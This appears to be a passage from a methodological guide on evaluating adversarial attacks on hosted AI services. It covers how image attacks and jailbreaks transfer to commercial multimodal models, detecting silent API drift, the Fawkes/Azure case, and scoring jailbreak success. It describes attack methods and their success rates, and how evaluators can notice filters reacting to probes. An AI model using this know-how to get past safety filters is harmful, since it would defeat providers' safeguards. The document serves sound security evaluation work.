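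Targets also differ in which attacks work on them. *PHANTOM* (2026), a dataset of attacks on models that take both images and text, applies one fixed set of attacks to 15 models. The most widely effective attack works on almost all of them, except Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Those two are particularly vulnerable to a different attack, which is less effective on the open models. An evaluator who used only the first attack would have called Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 the most secure.

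### How knowledge of the target leaks in

Researchers often call a transfer test black-box even though the surrogate and the target have much in common. In a typical experiment, they build the attack on one public model trained on ImageNet and treat other such models as unknown targets. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) lists 18 earlier attacks, and in nearly all of them the surrogate and the target had overlapping training data and used the same labels.

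To measure how much this helps, they downloaded about 2 million pictures from sources such as Flickr and Google, using ImageNet's class names as search terms. They trained surrogates on 2, 14 or 25 classes from this collection and used them to attack ordinary ImageNet models. Then they repeated the attack with surrogates trained on ImageNet itself, with all 1,000 of the targets' classes. The table shows how far the targets' accuracy fell, in percent.

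| Surrogates used together | Separate data, 25 classes | Shared data, 1,000 shared classes |
|---|---|---|
| Three models | 53.9 | 57.8 |
| Four models, two of them VGGs | 57.1 | 67.5 |
| Four models, two of them ResNets | 58.1 | 71.9 |

Knowing how many classes the target has may also help. With the three-model group and separate data, accuracy fell by 34% with 2 classes, 40% with 14 and 54% with 25. The last group in the table was an exception to this trend, doing slightly better with 14 classes than with 25.

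The shared knowledge may not explain the whole difference, because the ImageNet surrogates had also learned from far more pictures and may have been better models. The "separate" condition also wasn't completely blind, because the researchers searched for pictures by ImageNet's class names. Still, a result in the right-hand column is a poor estimate of what an outsider could do to a company's private model. Zheng and colleagues found that attacks also transfer more easily between models trained with the same strategy, which is another form of leakage.

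For a hosted service, the evaluator usually can't rule out overlap between the surrogate and the target, and the provider may have built the service around a component that the evaluator uses as a surrogate. The threat model should mark this overlap as unknown. It should also list the choices the evaluator made after seeing the target's answers, because those choices are a separate source of leakage.

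### Picking the winner on the target

Suppose an evaluator tries 20 variants of an attack on 100 inputs each and reports the best. If every variant truly succeeds 10% of the time, each measured rate has a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 100), or 3 points. On average, the highest of 20 independent normal draws lies 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The winner will therefore show about

10% + 1.87 × 3 points = 15.6%

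on average, although it is no better than the rest. (An exact binomial calculation gives 15.9%.) With 1,000 inputs per variant, the winner would show about 11.8%. The bias is usually smaller when all the variants use the same inputs, because their results then tend to rise and fall together.

To correct for this, the evaluator can choose the variant on one set of inputs and measure its success on another. This removes the bias from picking a variant that happened to do well on the first set, but the variant may still be suited to the particular service the evaluator tuned it on. To claim that an attack works on services in general, the evaluator also needs to test it on services that played no part in choosing the variant.

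Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) come close to doing both in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. They attacked multimodal language models, which take images as well as text, by altering one photograph so that the model describes it as if it were another. They chose three of the attack's settings by trying several values on 100 pairs of photographs, using the same six hosted models on which they later reported their main results. They then ran the attack on 1,000 pairs and, in August 2026, tested it on five newer hosted models.

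| Attack | Six models, 100 pairs | Same six models, 1,000 pairs | Five newer models, same 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues' attack | 85.5% | 75.0% | 66.7% |
| MPCAttack | 69.0% | 58.9% | 45.2% |
| M-Attack-v2 | 63.8% | 53.7% | 41.7% |

The fall from 85.5% to 75.0% apparently happened mostly because the 100 pairs were easier than the rest. The two rival attacks fell by 10.1 points each, and tuning on those pairs can't explain their falls because their settings came from earlier papers. Tuning accounts for perhaps half a point of the 10.5-point fall, though the true effect could be slightly larger if the 1,000 pairs include the original 100. Without the rivals' results, nobody could have separated the effect of tuning from the difference in difficulty.

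There is also little sign that the settings suited only the first six models, since the tuned attack's success rate fell less on the newer models than its rivals' did. But all 11 models come from three companies, and the results cluster by company. The attack's average success rate is about 63% on OpenAI's five models, 77% on Anthropic's three and 79% on Google's three. For prediction, the 11 models are therefore closer to three separate targets than to 11. A stricter test would tune the attack on two companies' models and measure it on the third's.

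### From failed transfer to hosted models

Two years earlier, evidence on multimodal models suggested the opposite. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tried to make images that would get a model to comply with harmful requests. They worked with more than 40 open models and used Claude 3 Opus to score how harmful and helpful the answers were. An image optimised on one model always jailbroke that model but had little or no effect on any other. An image optimised on eight models at once jailbroke all eight but failed on every model outside the group.

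They found transfer only between near-copies. When the target had the same starting weights as the surrogate and some extra training data, the score rose from about 15% without the attack to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the surrogate. They also tested later versions of a single model as its training continued. After three passes through the training data, instead of the surrogate's one, the target scored about 40%, compared with about 30% for an unoptimised image. Combining eight close relatives of a target, which an outsider rarely has for a commercial model, raised its score almost to the maximum, except for one target that had gone through a different sequence of training stages.

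Jia and colleagues' 2026 results look like a complete reversal. Their surrogates were all public models: three versions of CLIP, which links images to text, plus DINOv2 and InternVL3-1B. The attack could change each pixel by at most 16/255. The six main targets were two models each from Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families, and success ranged from 67.2% on GPT-5.4 to 82.2% on Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI released the original CLIP, but its GPT models were the hardest to fool, so any shared ancestry gave the attack no obvious advantage.

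To score an attempt, the researchers asked the target model to describe both the altered photograph and the photograph the attack was imitating. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, then rated how similar the two descriptions were, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as success. Unrelated photographs might sometimes reach 0.5 by chance, but that can explain hardly any of the 75% success rate. One of the weakest attacks in the same comparison used the same surrogates and the same limit on pixel changes, and its success rate averaged 0.1% on the six hosted models.

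The threshold matters far more. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports results at a threshold of 0.9. The table compares the two papers' results for two attacks on two hosted models that both papers tested.

| Attack and hosted model | Average similarity, Jia and colleagues | Success at 0.5 | Average similarity, Frequency-Domain paper | Success at 0.9 |
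|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack on GPT-5.4 | 0.255 | 21.9% | 0.268 | 0.3% |
| FOA on GPT-5.4 | 0.296 | 29.6% | 0.300 | 0.6% |
| M-Attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.384 | 42.5% | 0.402 | 3.1% |
| FOA on Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.417 | 47.4% | 0.444 | 3.5% |

The average similarities are nearly equal, so the attacks did about as well in both studies. The success rates differ by a factor of 13 or more, almost certainly because the thresholds differ. At a threshold of 0.9, even the strongest attack in the later table columns, the Frequency-Domain paper's own, had a success rate of at most 15% on any hosted model. These attacks can often make a model mention the wrong subject, but they rarely make it describe the imitated photograph closely.

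*On Success and Simplicity* (2026) measures success differently, by altering a picture and its caption and asking the model whether the two match. Three attacks each score 90% or 91% on the open model LLaVA-Mistral-7B, but between 50% and 67% on two open Qwen models. LLaVA may be easy to fool, or it may often say "no match" to ordinary pairs as well. Its answers to the unaltered pairs would serve as a control and settle the question. Among small hosted models, the GPT-5 series was more robust than the GPT-4.1 series. To limit costs, the researchers tested the larger GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on only the first 1,000 altered pairs, rather than the 5,000 they had used for the open models.

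A newer model isn't always harder to attack, so its transfer rate can't be estimated simply by lowering an older model's rate to allow for security improvements. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports 69.2% success on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on its successor, Claude 4.7. In Jia and colleagues' tests, success fell from 69.6% on GPT-5.5 to between 56% and 61% on three GPT-5.6 models, but rose from 77.6% on Gemini 3.5 Flash to 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash.

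### Why some attacks transfer and others don't

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of the 2024 failures. It distinguishes attacks on a model's input from attacks on its internal representation, the list of numbers into which the model converts the input. Suppose two models give the same answer to every input, but the second model's internal numbers are a rotated version of the first's. A change to the input affects both models equally, but a change designed for the first model's internal numbers will usually point in the wrong direction when added to the second's.

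For a random rotation, the harm to the second model as a fraction of the harm to the first averages zero, with a variance of 1/H, where H is the length of the list. With H = 4,096, the fraction is typically about 1.2% in size, and the second model is as likely to benefit as to be harmed.

Gupta and colleagues argue that pictures, although they are inputs, behave more like internal changes in the models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested. On this account, that would make image jailbreaks less likely to transfer. Those models attach a separate image encoder to a language model through a connecting layer. Each model learns its own connecting layer, and so represents pictures in its own way. When Gupta and colleagues optimised this layer's output directly, the attacks did transfer. Text jailbreaks, which bypass these image representations, also transferred between models of this kind, although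 a single attack could succeed from 0% to 100% of the time depending on the target.

The theory has limits, which its authors acknowledge. Real models differ by more than a rotation, the measures of similarity are rough, and the experiments cover only models with a separate image encoder. Still, the theory helps explain Jia and colleagues' success. Schaeffer and colleagues optimised one image to produce chosen answers to many harmful requests, which relied on the surrogate's own internal representation. Jia and colleagues altered each photograph so that five public models would all represent it like a different photograph. Models that describe pictures well probably have to represent their content in somewhat similar ways. Also, a model doesn't have to override its refusal training to describe a photograph wrongly. Much of the apparent disagreement between the two studies therefore comes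 from testing different things.

*Seeing No Evil* (2026) is harder to reconcile with the earlier failures because it reports successful image jailbreaks on hosted models. The researchers built the images on the open model Qwen-VL, allowed each pixel to change by up to 32/255 and used GPT-4 as the judge. Average success was 17.0% on GPT-4o, 29.6% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 34.8% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. An older attack scored 10.0%, 5.9% and 11.6% in the same test. Unless the older attack made the models more cautious, their rates without any attack were no higher than these, so the new images added at least 7, 24 and 23 percentage points. Success also depended heavily on the requests, ranging on Gemini from 11.4% for one set of harmful requests to 58.7% for another. Schaeffer and colleagues had said they were not claiming that such attacks were impossible, and these results support their caution.

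In theory, text jailbreaks should transfer because all language models take text as input, and many do transfer to GPT-4.1. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) lists seven existing attacks with success rates between 4% and 43% on that model. All seven scored zero on GPT-5. Two models from the same company are unlikely to differ that much in how they understand a sentence, so the more probable cause is better refusal training or filtering, which the theory doesn't cover. An evaluator with only those seven attacks might have concluded that text jailbreaks no longer transfer to GPT-5, but the paper's own strongest attack, which did only slightly better than the best of the seven on GPT-4.1, succeeded 18.7% of the time on GPT-5.

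## Checking whether the service changed

Drift is any change over time in how a service responds to the same inputs, whether or not the provider announces it. A switch from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 comes with a new name, so everyone knows that old test results may no longer hold, but services also change while keeping their names. Drift can make the result of a single test harder to interpret. If an evaluator tests two attacks in different months, drift can also make one attack look more effective than the other when only the service has changed.

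### What can change behind one name

Almost every part of a hosted system can change separately. Most of the examples below come from two studies of language model services, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) and *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026).

- The provider can train the model further or replace it. On 29 January 2026 the hosting company Together AI began sending requests for the open model Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to an entirely different model, Ministral-3-14B.
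- The provider can quantize the model, which means storing its weights at lower precision. This saves memory and money but slightly alters the answers.
- The system prompt can change. In 2025 the version of xAI's chatbot Grok on the social network X ran with a modified system prompt on three occasions. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third.
- The provider can retune an input or output filter without touching the model.
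- The router can start sending some requests to a lighter model or a badly configured server. Infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak, and nobody detected them for weeks.
- The provider can change the chips and software that run the model, or default settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the answers are.

A change that affects ordinary users may not affect an attacker, and vice versa. For example, a retuned filter might stop an attack completely without changing any answers to ordinary queries.

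### Pinned names, moving names and retirement

Providers of language models typically offer pinned versions, which are meant to stay fixed and often have a date in their names, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. A shorter name, such as gpt-4o, is usually an alias for whichever version the provider currently prefers, and that can change at any time. An evaluator should use the pinned name if there is one, and should also record any model name the service reports with each answer.

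Pinned versions also have retirement dates, after which the provider rejects requests or sends them to a successor. An evaluator who plans a three-month test needs a version with more than three months left before retirement. After the version is retired, nobody outside the provider can repeat the test.

A provider that offers a pinned model name mainly promises to keep the model the same. The promise may not cover the filters, system prompt, numerical precision or hardware. The provider may also only host the model, as in the Together AI case. There, the name included a version number and the company announced the switch in its public changelog, but a test that ran through 29 January would still have covered two different models.

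### How often services change

The best evidence for older kinds of AI service comes from Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *HAPI*. They sent the same images, recordings and texts to services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and others between 2020 and 2022, and stored 1,761,417 answers. Performance shifted in more than 60% of the 63 pairings of a service with a dataset. The shifts went both ways, even within one service. Google's image labelling got 1% worse on one dataset and 3.7% better on another.

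Accuracy can hide most of a change. On a set of 2,000 spoken digits, IBM's speech service became 4 percentage points more accurate between 2020 and 2021, but 20.6% of its answers changed. As many as 8% of the recordings could have gone from right to wrong while 12% went from wrong to right. Chen and colleagues therefore also report the prediction overlap,

PO = (inputs that get the same label on both dates) ÷ (all inputs),

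which was 79.4% for IBM. An evaluator of an image service can calculate this by storing the labels for a few hundred ordinary pictures and sending the same pictures again later. At the price Google charged in 2022, $15 per 10,000 pictures, checking 500 would cost 75 cents. Sending them twice on the first day shows how much overlap to expect when nothing has changed.

A service's confidence scores can change even when its labels don't. Microsoft's speech service became about 32% more confident on the spoken digits in the same year, although its accuracy fell by 1.5%. Mao and colleagues counted only labels above a fixed confidence threshold when they tested their four image services. In any attack test that does this, the measured success rate can change if the provider rescales its scores, even if the ranking of labels stays the same.

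The three services that recognised facial emotions gave nearly identical answers throughout. But Chen and colleagues tested each service only two or three times, so their data can't show when a service changed or how many times.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 language model endpoints (each is one model as served by one provider) every hour for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 of the endpoints.

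| Provider | Changes per endpoint per year | Suspected changes | Endpoints | Total years of monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 2.2 | 9 | 14 | 4.1 |
| Lambda | 1.9 | 6 | 18 | 3.2 |
| Azure | 1.3 | 2 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Crusoe | 1.0 | 1 | 4 | 1.1 |
| Nebius | 0.9 | 7 | 36 | 8.2 |
| Chutes | 0.8 | 11 | 71 | 13.0 |
| xAI | 0.4 | 1 | 14 | 2.8 |
| OpenAI | 0 | none | 19 | 6.9 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | none | 8 | 1.8 |
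| DeepSeek | 0 | none | 1 | 0.1 |
| All | 0.86 | 37 | 189 | 42.8 |

At the average rate of 0.86 changes a year, a 30-day test has about a 7% chance of at least one change, and a 90-day test about a 19% chance. At the Fireworks rate, the chances are about 17% and 42%. These figures assume that changes arrive independently and at a steady rate, which is only roughly true. OpenAI's models showed no changes in 6.9 years of monitoring, but their true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.4 a year.

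The researchers had no way to confirm the changes. They asked several providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The count is probably too low, because the researchers flagged a change only when their measure rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and host, so the table is better evidence about companies that host other people's models than about the large developers' own services.

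The 2026 study by Chauvin and colleagues used a different test and different endpoints, and found lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days. At the 2025 rate, it would have found about three. Because the numbers are so small, chance could explain part of the gap, but neither study suggests that an evaluator can ignore drift over a test of several months.

### Comparing two piles of answers

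A language model can give two different answers to the same prompt within a minute, so one changed answer doesn't show that the service changed. Small differences remain even without deliberate randomness, because the service processes many customers' requests together and the combination of requests affects the arithmetic. A test for drift therefore has to compare distributions of answers.

Model equality testing does this with text alone. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, describe the procedure, which an evaluator can use to compare a service with its earlier self:

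1. Send a fixed set of prompts several times and store the answers. Cai and colleagues used 25 short strings from Wikipedia and kept up to 50 tokens (words or word fragments) of each answer.
2. Do the same again on the later date.
3. Take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions where both have the same token. Average this count for pairs of old answers, pairs of new answers, and mixed pairs.
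4. Calculate the distance: (old pairs) + (new pairs) − 2 × (mixed pairs).
5. Mix all the answers together, deal them at random into two piles, and recalculate the distance. Repeat this 1,000 times.

Suppose old pairs agree at 12 positions on average, new pairs also at 12, and mixed pairs at 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If nothing had changed, mixed pairs would agree about as often as the others, and the distance would be close to zero. If 10 of the 1,000 random deals give a distance of 6 or more, the p-value is 0.01, and the service has probably changed.

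The method misses many small changes. When Cai and colleagues replaced smaller models with quantized versions, the test detected the switch less than 20% of the time, and usually about 5%, its false alarm rate. It did better on larger models, but not if the quantized version answered only 20% of the requests, so a router could easily send that share of requests to another model without being detected.

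### Tracking probabilities and near-ties

Some services return the log probabilities of the most likely next tokens along with the text. These numbers reveal much more than the text does, because they can move slightly without changing the answer. The 2025 method by Chauvin and colleagues sends a single letter, "x", and asks for one token of output. After ten repeats on each date, the evaluator averages the log probability of each token and calculates

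S = average over tokens of |old average − new average|.

For example, if the averages for three tokens move from −0.50, −1.20 and −3.00 to −0.52, −1.10 and −3.30, then S = (0.02 + 0.10 + 0.30) ÷ 3 = 0.14. To check whether 0.14 is unusual, the evaluator again randomly splits the 20 responses into two groups many times and counts how often S is at least 0.14.

To measure sensitivity, the researchers made 290 altered versions of five open models by training them a little more, adding noise to their weights or deleting some of them. The method could often detect a single step of extra training. It reliably detected the deletion of about one weight in a thousand, while model equality testing required the deletion of about half the weights. All the methods had trouble detecting changes made with LoRA, a form of training that alters the weights much less.

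The main drawback is that many services don't return log probabilities. In 2025, only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for language model services, returned them. According to a March 2025 list by Cai and colleagues, OpenAI returned them for up to 20 tokens and Anthropic didn't return them at all. Access can also change without notice. Within one hour on 24 September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter stopped accepting requests for fewer than 16 tokens of output.

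The 2026 method, B3IT, needs only text. It looks for prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally likely. Such a prompt produces both answers even at temperature zero, where the model should always output the most likely token. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and one answer disappears. The evaluator finds these prompts by sending many very short inputs three times each and keeping those that give different answers. The researchers then sampled up to five such prompts 50 times each as a reference, and three times each at every later check.

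The check needs several prompts because, even if the two first tokens are still equally likely, three samples from one prompt will agree by chance a quarter of the time. With five prompts, the chance that the samples agree on every one is only about one in 1,000 (1/4⁵). The researchers found at least one suitable prompt on 78% of 131 endpoints. The method fails if the service hides the model's first tokens, as happens with some reasoning models.

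The table compares how well the methods tell altered models from unaltered ones. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The prices are for hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1 rates.

| Method | What the evaluator needs | Score | Price per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Text | 0.67 | $146 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | Text and the correct answers | 0.88 | $332 |
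| Tracking log probabilities | Log probabilities | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| B3IT | Text at temperature zero | 0.90 | $2.20 |

The B3IT figures come from the later study, which used more models and a wider range of changes, so B3IT's score isn't strictly comparable with the others. In that study, model equality testing at temperature zero scored 0.88 and cost $67 a year. All of these methods are cheap for someone running one attack test rather than monitoring for a year. Model equality testing costs about 33 cents per comparison at these prices.

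None of these tests identifies the cause of a change. In one of the 37 cases from 2025, the displayed tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the provider converted tokens to text. Such a change might not affect any attack. After a positive result, the evaluator should look more closely and analyse the results from before and after the change separately.

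### Checking that the model is the advertised one

An evaluator testing an open model through a hosting company may also want to know whether the company is really serving that model. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test to detect companies that send some requests to a cheaper substitute. Substitution is hard to detect because honest companies also serve the same model with different temperatures, system prompts and penalties for repeated words.

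Their method needs a copy of the advertised model's weights. The evaluator sends 200 ordinary prompts and runs each response through the local copy, which gives the surprise of every token (the negative log of its probability). The score of a response is

z = (total surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation.

An honest company's settings tend to shift all the scores together. The method therefore finds the temperature at which the 200 scores add up to roughly zero, then counts the responses that still score above 3. A substitute model tends to leave more of these outliers. The evaluator sets the limit on outliers by running the real model locally under 16 to 19 plausible configurations. In the experiments, the limit was between 5 and 8 of the 200 responses.

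The test's false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 endpoints that the researchers classed as honest. When a substitute answered 10% of requests, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Under the same calibration, adapted versions of two other tests practically never detected 10% substitution in the main settings. One was model equality testing, and the other ranks each response among 100 generated locally. One audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took a few minutes on one graphics processor.

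The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model. In one setting with longer responses, the test detected it at most 7% of the time, even when the older release answered a quarter of the requests. This is a problem for attack tests because a provider could easily still be running the previous release, which may refuse different requests. Outsiders also can't use the test on closed models, because they don't have the weights.

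A service can pass this test even if it has changed. Mei and colleagues designed the test to ignore legitimate changes of temperature and many changes of other settings, but such changes can affect an attack. An evaluator of a hosted open model therefore needs this test to identify the target and one of the drift tests to check whether it has changed.

### Probes that a filter would notice

All the tests above send harmless text. A filter that blocks only suspicious requests will let through the letter "x" or a line from Wikipedia both before and after an update, so these tests will show no change even if the provider has just blocked the attack being evaluated.

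The evaluator therefore also needs to repeat known attack inputs. These should be exact copies of saved files or text, with several from each kind of attack in the study, because a filter can stop one kind without affecting another. They should include both inputs that worked and inputs that failed, since a provider can also loosen a filter. A few harmless requests on sensitive subjects would show whether the service has become more cautious in general.

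Rerunning a small set of attack inputs can be enough to detect a large change. Suppose the evaluator has 20 inputs that succeeded every time in earlier runs, and the provider then updates its filter to block 15% of such inputs. The chance that the update blocks at least one of the 20 is about 96% (1 − 0.85²⁰). Inputs that worked only some of the time are less informative, because a new failure may be due to chance.

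If a tester repeats attack inputs, the provider may collect them and train a filter on them, or flag the account that sends them. Holding some inputs back until the end of the test helps to detect this. If the inputs sent every week stop working but the held-back ones work when first sent, the provider has probably reacted to the probes. Cai and colleagues describe a similar problem with harmless probes. A provider that recognises well-known audit questions could send them to the advertised model and everything else to a cheaper one. New prompts that look like ordinary use reduce this risk.

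### The case of Fawkes

Fawkes, a tool that a University of Chicago team released in July 2020, shows how hard it is to explain a changed result afterwards. People use it to alter photographs of themselves before posting them online. If a face recognition service later stores those photographs as its record of a person, it should fail to recognise that person in new, unaltered pictures submitted for identification.

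The Fawkes team reported 100% protection against Microsoft's Azure Face service. After they uploaded 50 altered photographs of one team member, the service recognised none of 32 new ones. Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021), in *LowKey*, compared Fawkes with their own rival tool and found that Azure still recognised 74.2% of new pictures with Fawkes applied. In January 2021 two students, Janssen and Carton (2021), in *An exploration of the suitability of Fawkes for practical applications*, repeated the original test more closely and found no protection.

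| Test of Fawkes on Azure | People with altered photographs | New pictures recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Fawkes team, 2020 | 1 | 0% |
| Janssen and Carton | 1 | 100% |
| Cherepanova and colleagues | 100 out of 530 | 74.2% |
| Cherepanova and colleagues, without Fawkes | None | 90.5% |

Differences in the test data could explain part of the disagreement. Cherepanova and colleagues used a standard collection of photographs of 530 people, and Azure failed to recognise 9.5% of the new pictures without any protection. Fawkes raised that failure rate by only about 16 percentage points. The original test involved one person, whose face or photographs may have been unusually easy to protect.

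The protocol also differed. Cherepanova and colleagues criticised the original test for storing only 50 images, and stored nine tenths of each person's photographs in their own. Their results for Amazon's face service suggest that this mattered. The Fawkes team had also reported 100% protection on Amazon with its stronger setting, but in the later test Amazon recognised 77.5% of new pictures under Fawkes, much like Azure. No one seems to have reported a change to Amazon's service.

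But there is good evidence that Azure changed. Janssen and Carton ran a test close to the original, with one person, 70 altered photographs and 31 new ones, and got the opposite result. Stronger alterations lowered the service's average confidence from 96.6% to 79.3%, but it still identified the person in every picture. On 28 January 2021, the Fawkes team announced that Microsoft had made a significant change to its face recognition model. The team's experiments suggested that Microsoft had trained Azure to resist the released version of Fawkes. NDTV quoted Emily Wenger, a Fawkes developer, as saying that Azure "suddenly somehow became robust to cloaked images that we had generated".

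Wenger's remark is the most useful evidence because it concerns images the team already had. If the same files stop working on the same service, neither new data nor a new protocol can be the reason, so a change to Azure probably explains the students' result. Whether that change also explains the 74.2% is less clear, because the *LowKey* paper also came out in January 2021 and its tests may predate the change.

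*How to stop AI from recognizing your face in selfies* gives two possible causes for the change. Microsoft may have altered its algorithm, or the system may have seen so many Fawkes images that it learned to recognise them. The Fawkes team soon released an update that worked on Azure again. Someone who tested only the old version in early 2021 would have concluded that Azure was safe from this kind of attack, which would have been wrong a few months later.

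### Old inputs against later models

An updated tool can't protect photographs that a company has already collected. In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You from Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) point out that a person who alters their photographs before they are collected has to commit to one alteration, while the company can wait for a better model and apply it to the old photographs. Someone who alters the picture submitted for identification is in a better position because they can study the current service and adapt.

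They tested this on face recognition models that they ran themselves. The updated version of Fawkes, from April 2021, caused errors on 100% of pictures with the model it was designed to fool. It also worked on several other established models but failed on MagFace, released in March 2021. LowKey worked on MagFace but failed on a face recognition model that the researchers built from CLIP. When half of a person's pictures had the old Fawkes alterations and half had the new ones, the error rate on the model that the new version was designed to fool fell from 100% to 6%.

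Age doesn't explain all of these failures. The original Fawkes worked well only on the model it was designed to fool and failed on older models as well as newer ones, so the problem was poor transfer rather than decay over time. CLIP's resistance came from a different technique, not from years of progress, since OpenAI released CLIP in the same month as LowKey.

A separate experiment on ordinary image classification gives clearer evidence of decay. The researchers built adversarial examples using four models available around 2015. The examples worked well on other models of that time but hardly at all on much later ones. As Radiya-Dixit and colleagues note, this doesn't make the later models secure, since CLIP is still vulnerable to adversarial examples made for it.

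An evaluator can rerun an old attack in two ways. Sending the saved inputs again tests whether the service still responds to them as it did. Running the attack procedure again to build new inputs tests whether the method still works on the current service. If the saved inputs fail but the procedure succeeds, the provider may have blocked those inputs without fixing the underlying weakness. An evaluator who reports only one of these results should say which it is.

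### Running the attacks side by side

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether jailbreak A or B is more effective, and the provider installs a stricter filter in April. The numbers below are invented.

| True success rate | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 40% | 20% |
| Attack B | 50% | 30% |

Suppose attack A succeeds on 40% of requests in March and 20% in June, while attack B succeeds on 50% in March and 30% in June. B is better by 10 points in both months, but an evaluator who runs A in March and B in June will find A ahead by 10 points. Testing more requests would make this wrong answer look more certain. The same problem arises when a researcher compares a new attack with an old attack's published rate instead of running both. If the provider has since blocked the old attack, the new one will look like a bigger improvement than it is. If the provider has made the whole service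 stricter, the new attack may look worse than the old one even though it is better.

Alternating the attacks avoids this. With 200 requests, a schedule could look like this:

1. Before the test, send the harmless probes and the saved attack inputs several times, to learn how much the answers normally vary.
2. Divide the 200 requests at random into four blocks of 50.
3. For each request, run A, B and an older published attack within the same hour, in random order and with the same attempt budget.
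4. After each block, repeat the probes and compare the answers with those from the start.
5. After the last block, also send the attack inputs held back until then.

The order of the attacks has to be random because some changes to the service happen at regular times. If a provider switches to a lighter model when traffic is heavy, an evaluator who always runs A in the morning and B in the afternoon will again be testing them on different systems. Each attack should also have its own accounts, so that a ban triggered by A doesn't stop B. Swapping the accounts between the attacks after each block guards against the provider treating some accounts differently.

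When an attack takes days to find an input that works, the evaluator has to alternate the searches as well as the final attempts. Otherwise, if A searches in March and B searches in June, A's input may fail in June for the same reason the Fawkes photographs did, while B's search would have adapted to the new filter.

If the probes reveal a change, the evaluator should report separate rates for the results before and after it. Any block under way at the time may contain answers from both versions. The evaluator should set the rule for what counts as a change before the test starts, so that nobody can use a doubtful probe result as a reason to drop an inconvenient block. The rule should also allow for repeated checks. With four checks, each with a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. At 1% each, it falls to about 4%.

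Separate success rates for before and after a change matter most when the change affects one attack more than the other. Suppose the provider learns of attack A, perhaps because the evaluator reported it, and blocks most of it. A's success rate falls from 40% to 10%, while attack B's stays at 30%. If the test alternates between A and B and half of it runs before the change, the averages are 25% for A and 30% for B. B appears slightly better overall, but A was 10 points better before the change and 20 points worse after it.

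## Deciding what counts as a successful attack

An evaluator has to judge a model's answers to score a jailbreak, whereas most tests of image classifiers compare labels. Two evaluators can read the same answers and report very different success rates because they define success differently or because one makes more mistakes.

### Answers that neither refuse nor help

The simplest definition of a successful attack is any answer that isn't a refusal, but a model can answer without saying anything useful. Researchers had reported that translating forbidden requests into Scots Gaelic worked on GPT-4 43% of the time. When Souly, Lu and colleagues tried to reproduce this in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), the answers were generally empty or incoherent. The original published example of a success showed only part of an answer, and the full answers contained no usable instructions.

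Jailbreaks tend to make answers worse. Souly and colleagues tested 37 of them on Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its safety training. A jailbreak can't make Dolphin more willing to answer, so any difference between jailbreaks must come from their effect on quality. The jailbreaks that best stopped ordinary models from refusing tended to produce the worst answers from Dolphin. The researchers found the same pattern when they applied the jailbreaks to harmless exam questions and gave the resulting prompts to GPT-4o.

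An answer can also be detailed, relevant and wrong. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) had raters count an attempt to comply as harmful even if the instructions would fail in practice. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) required specific guidance, consistent enough for an expert to check, although their raters were not subject experts. Counting wrong instructions makes sense when testing whether the safeguards held, since a useless recipe still shows that the model didn't refuse, but less sense when testing whether the attack would help a criminal. For harassment, there may be no instructions to check because the text itself can be the harm, as Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. A test that covers several kinds of harm may therefore need several definitions of success.

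### Test requests that break no policy

A success rate also means little if the model was allowed to answer. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 requests, ten in each of 16 categories, that other researchers had written to violate major providers' usage policies. Even without an attack, the published success rates ranged from 31% on Llama 2 7B to 52% on Vicuna 7B, and in some categories they were between 80% and 94%. With attacks, the political category had the highest success rate on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, at over 80%. The researchers who wrote the requests found this notable because OpenAI prohibited political activities.

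Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten political requests with the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force at the time. That version prohibited political campaigning and lobbying, including campaign materials aimed at specific demographics.
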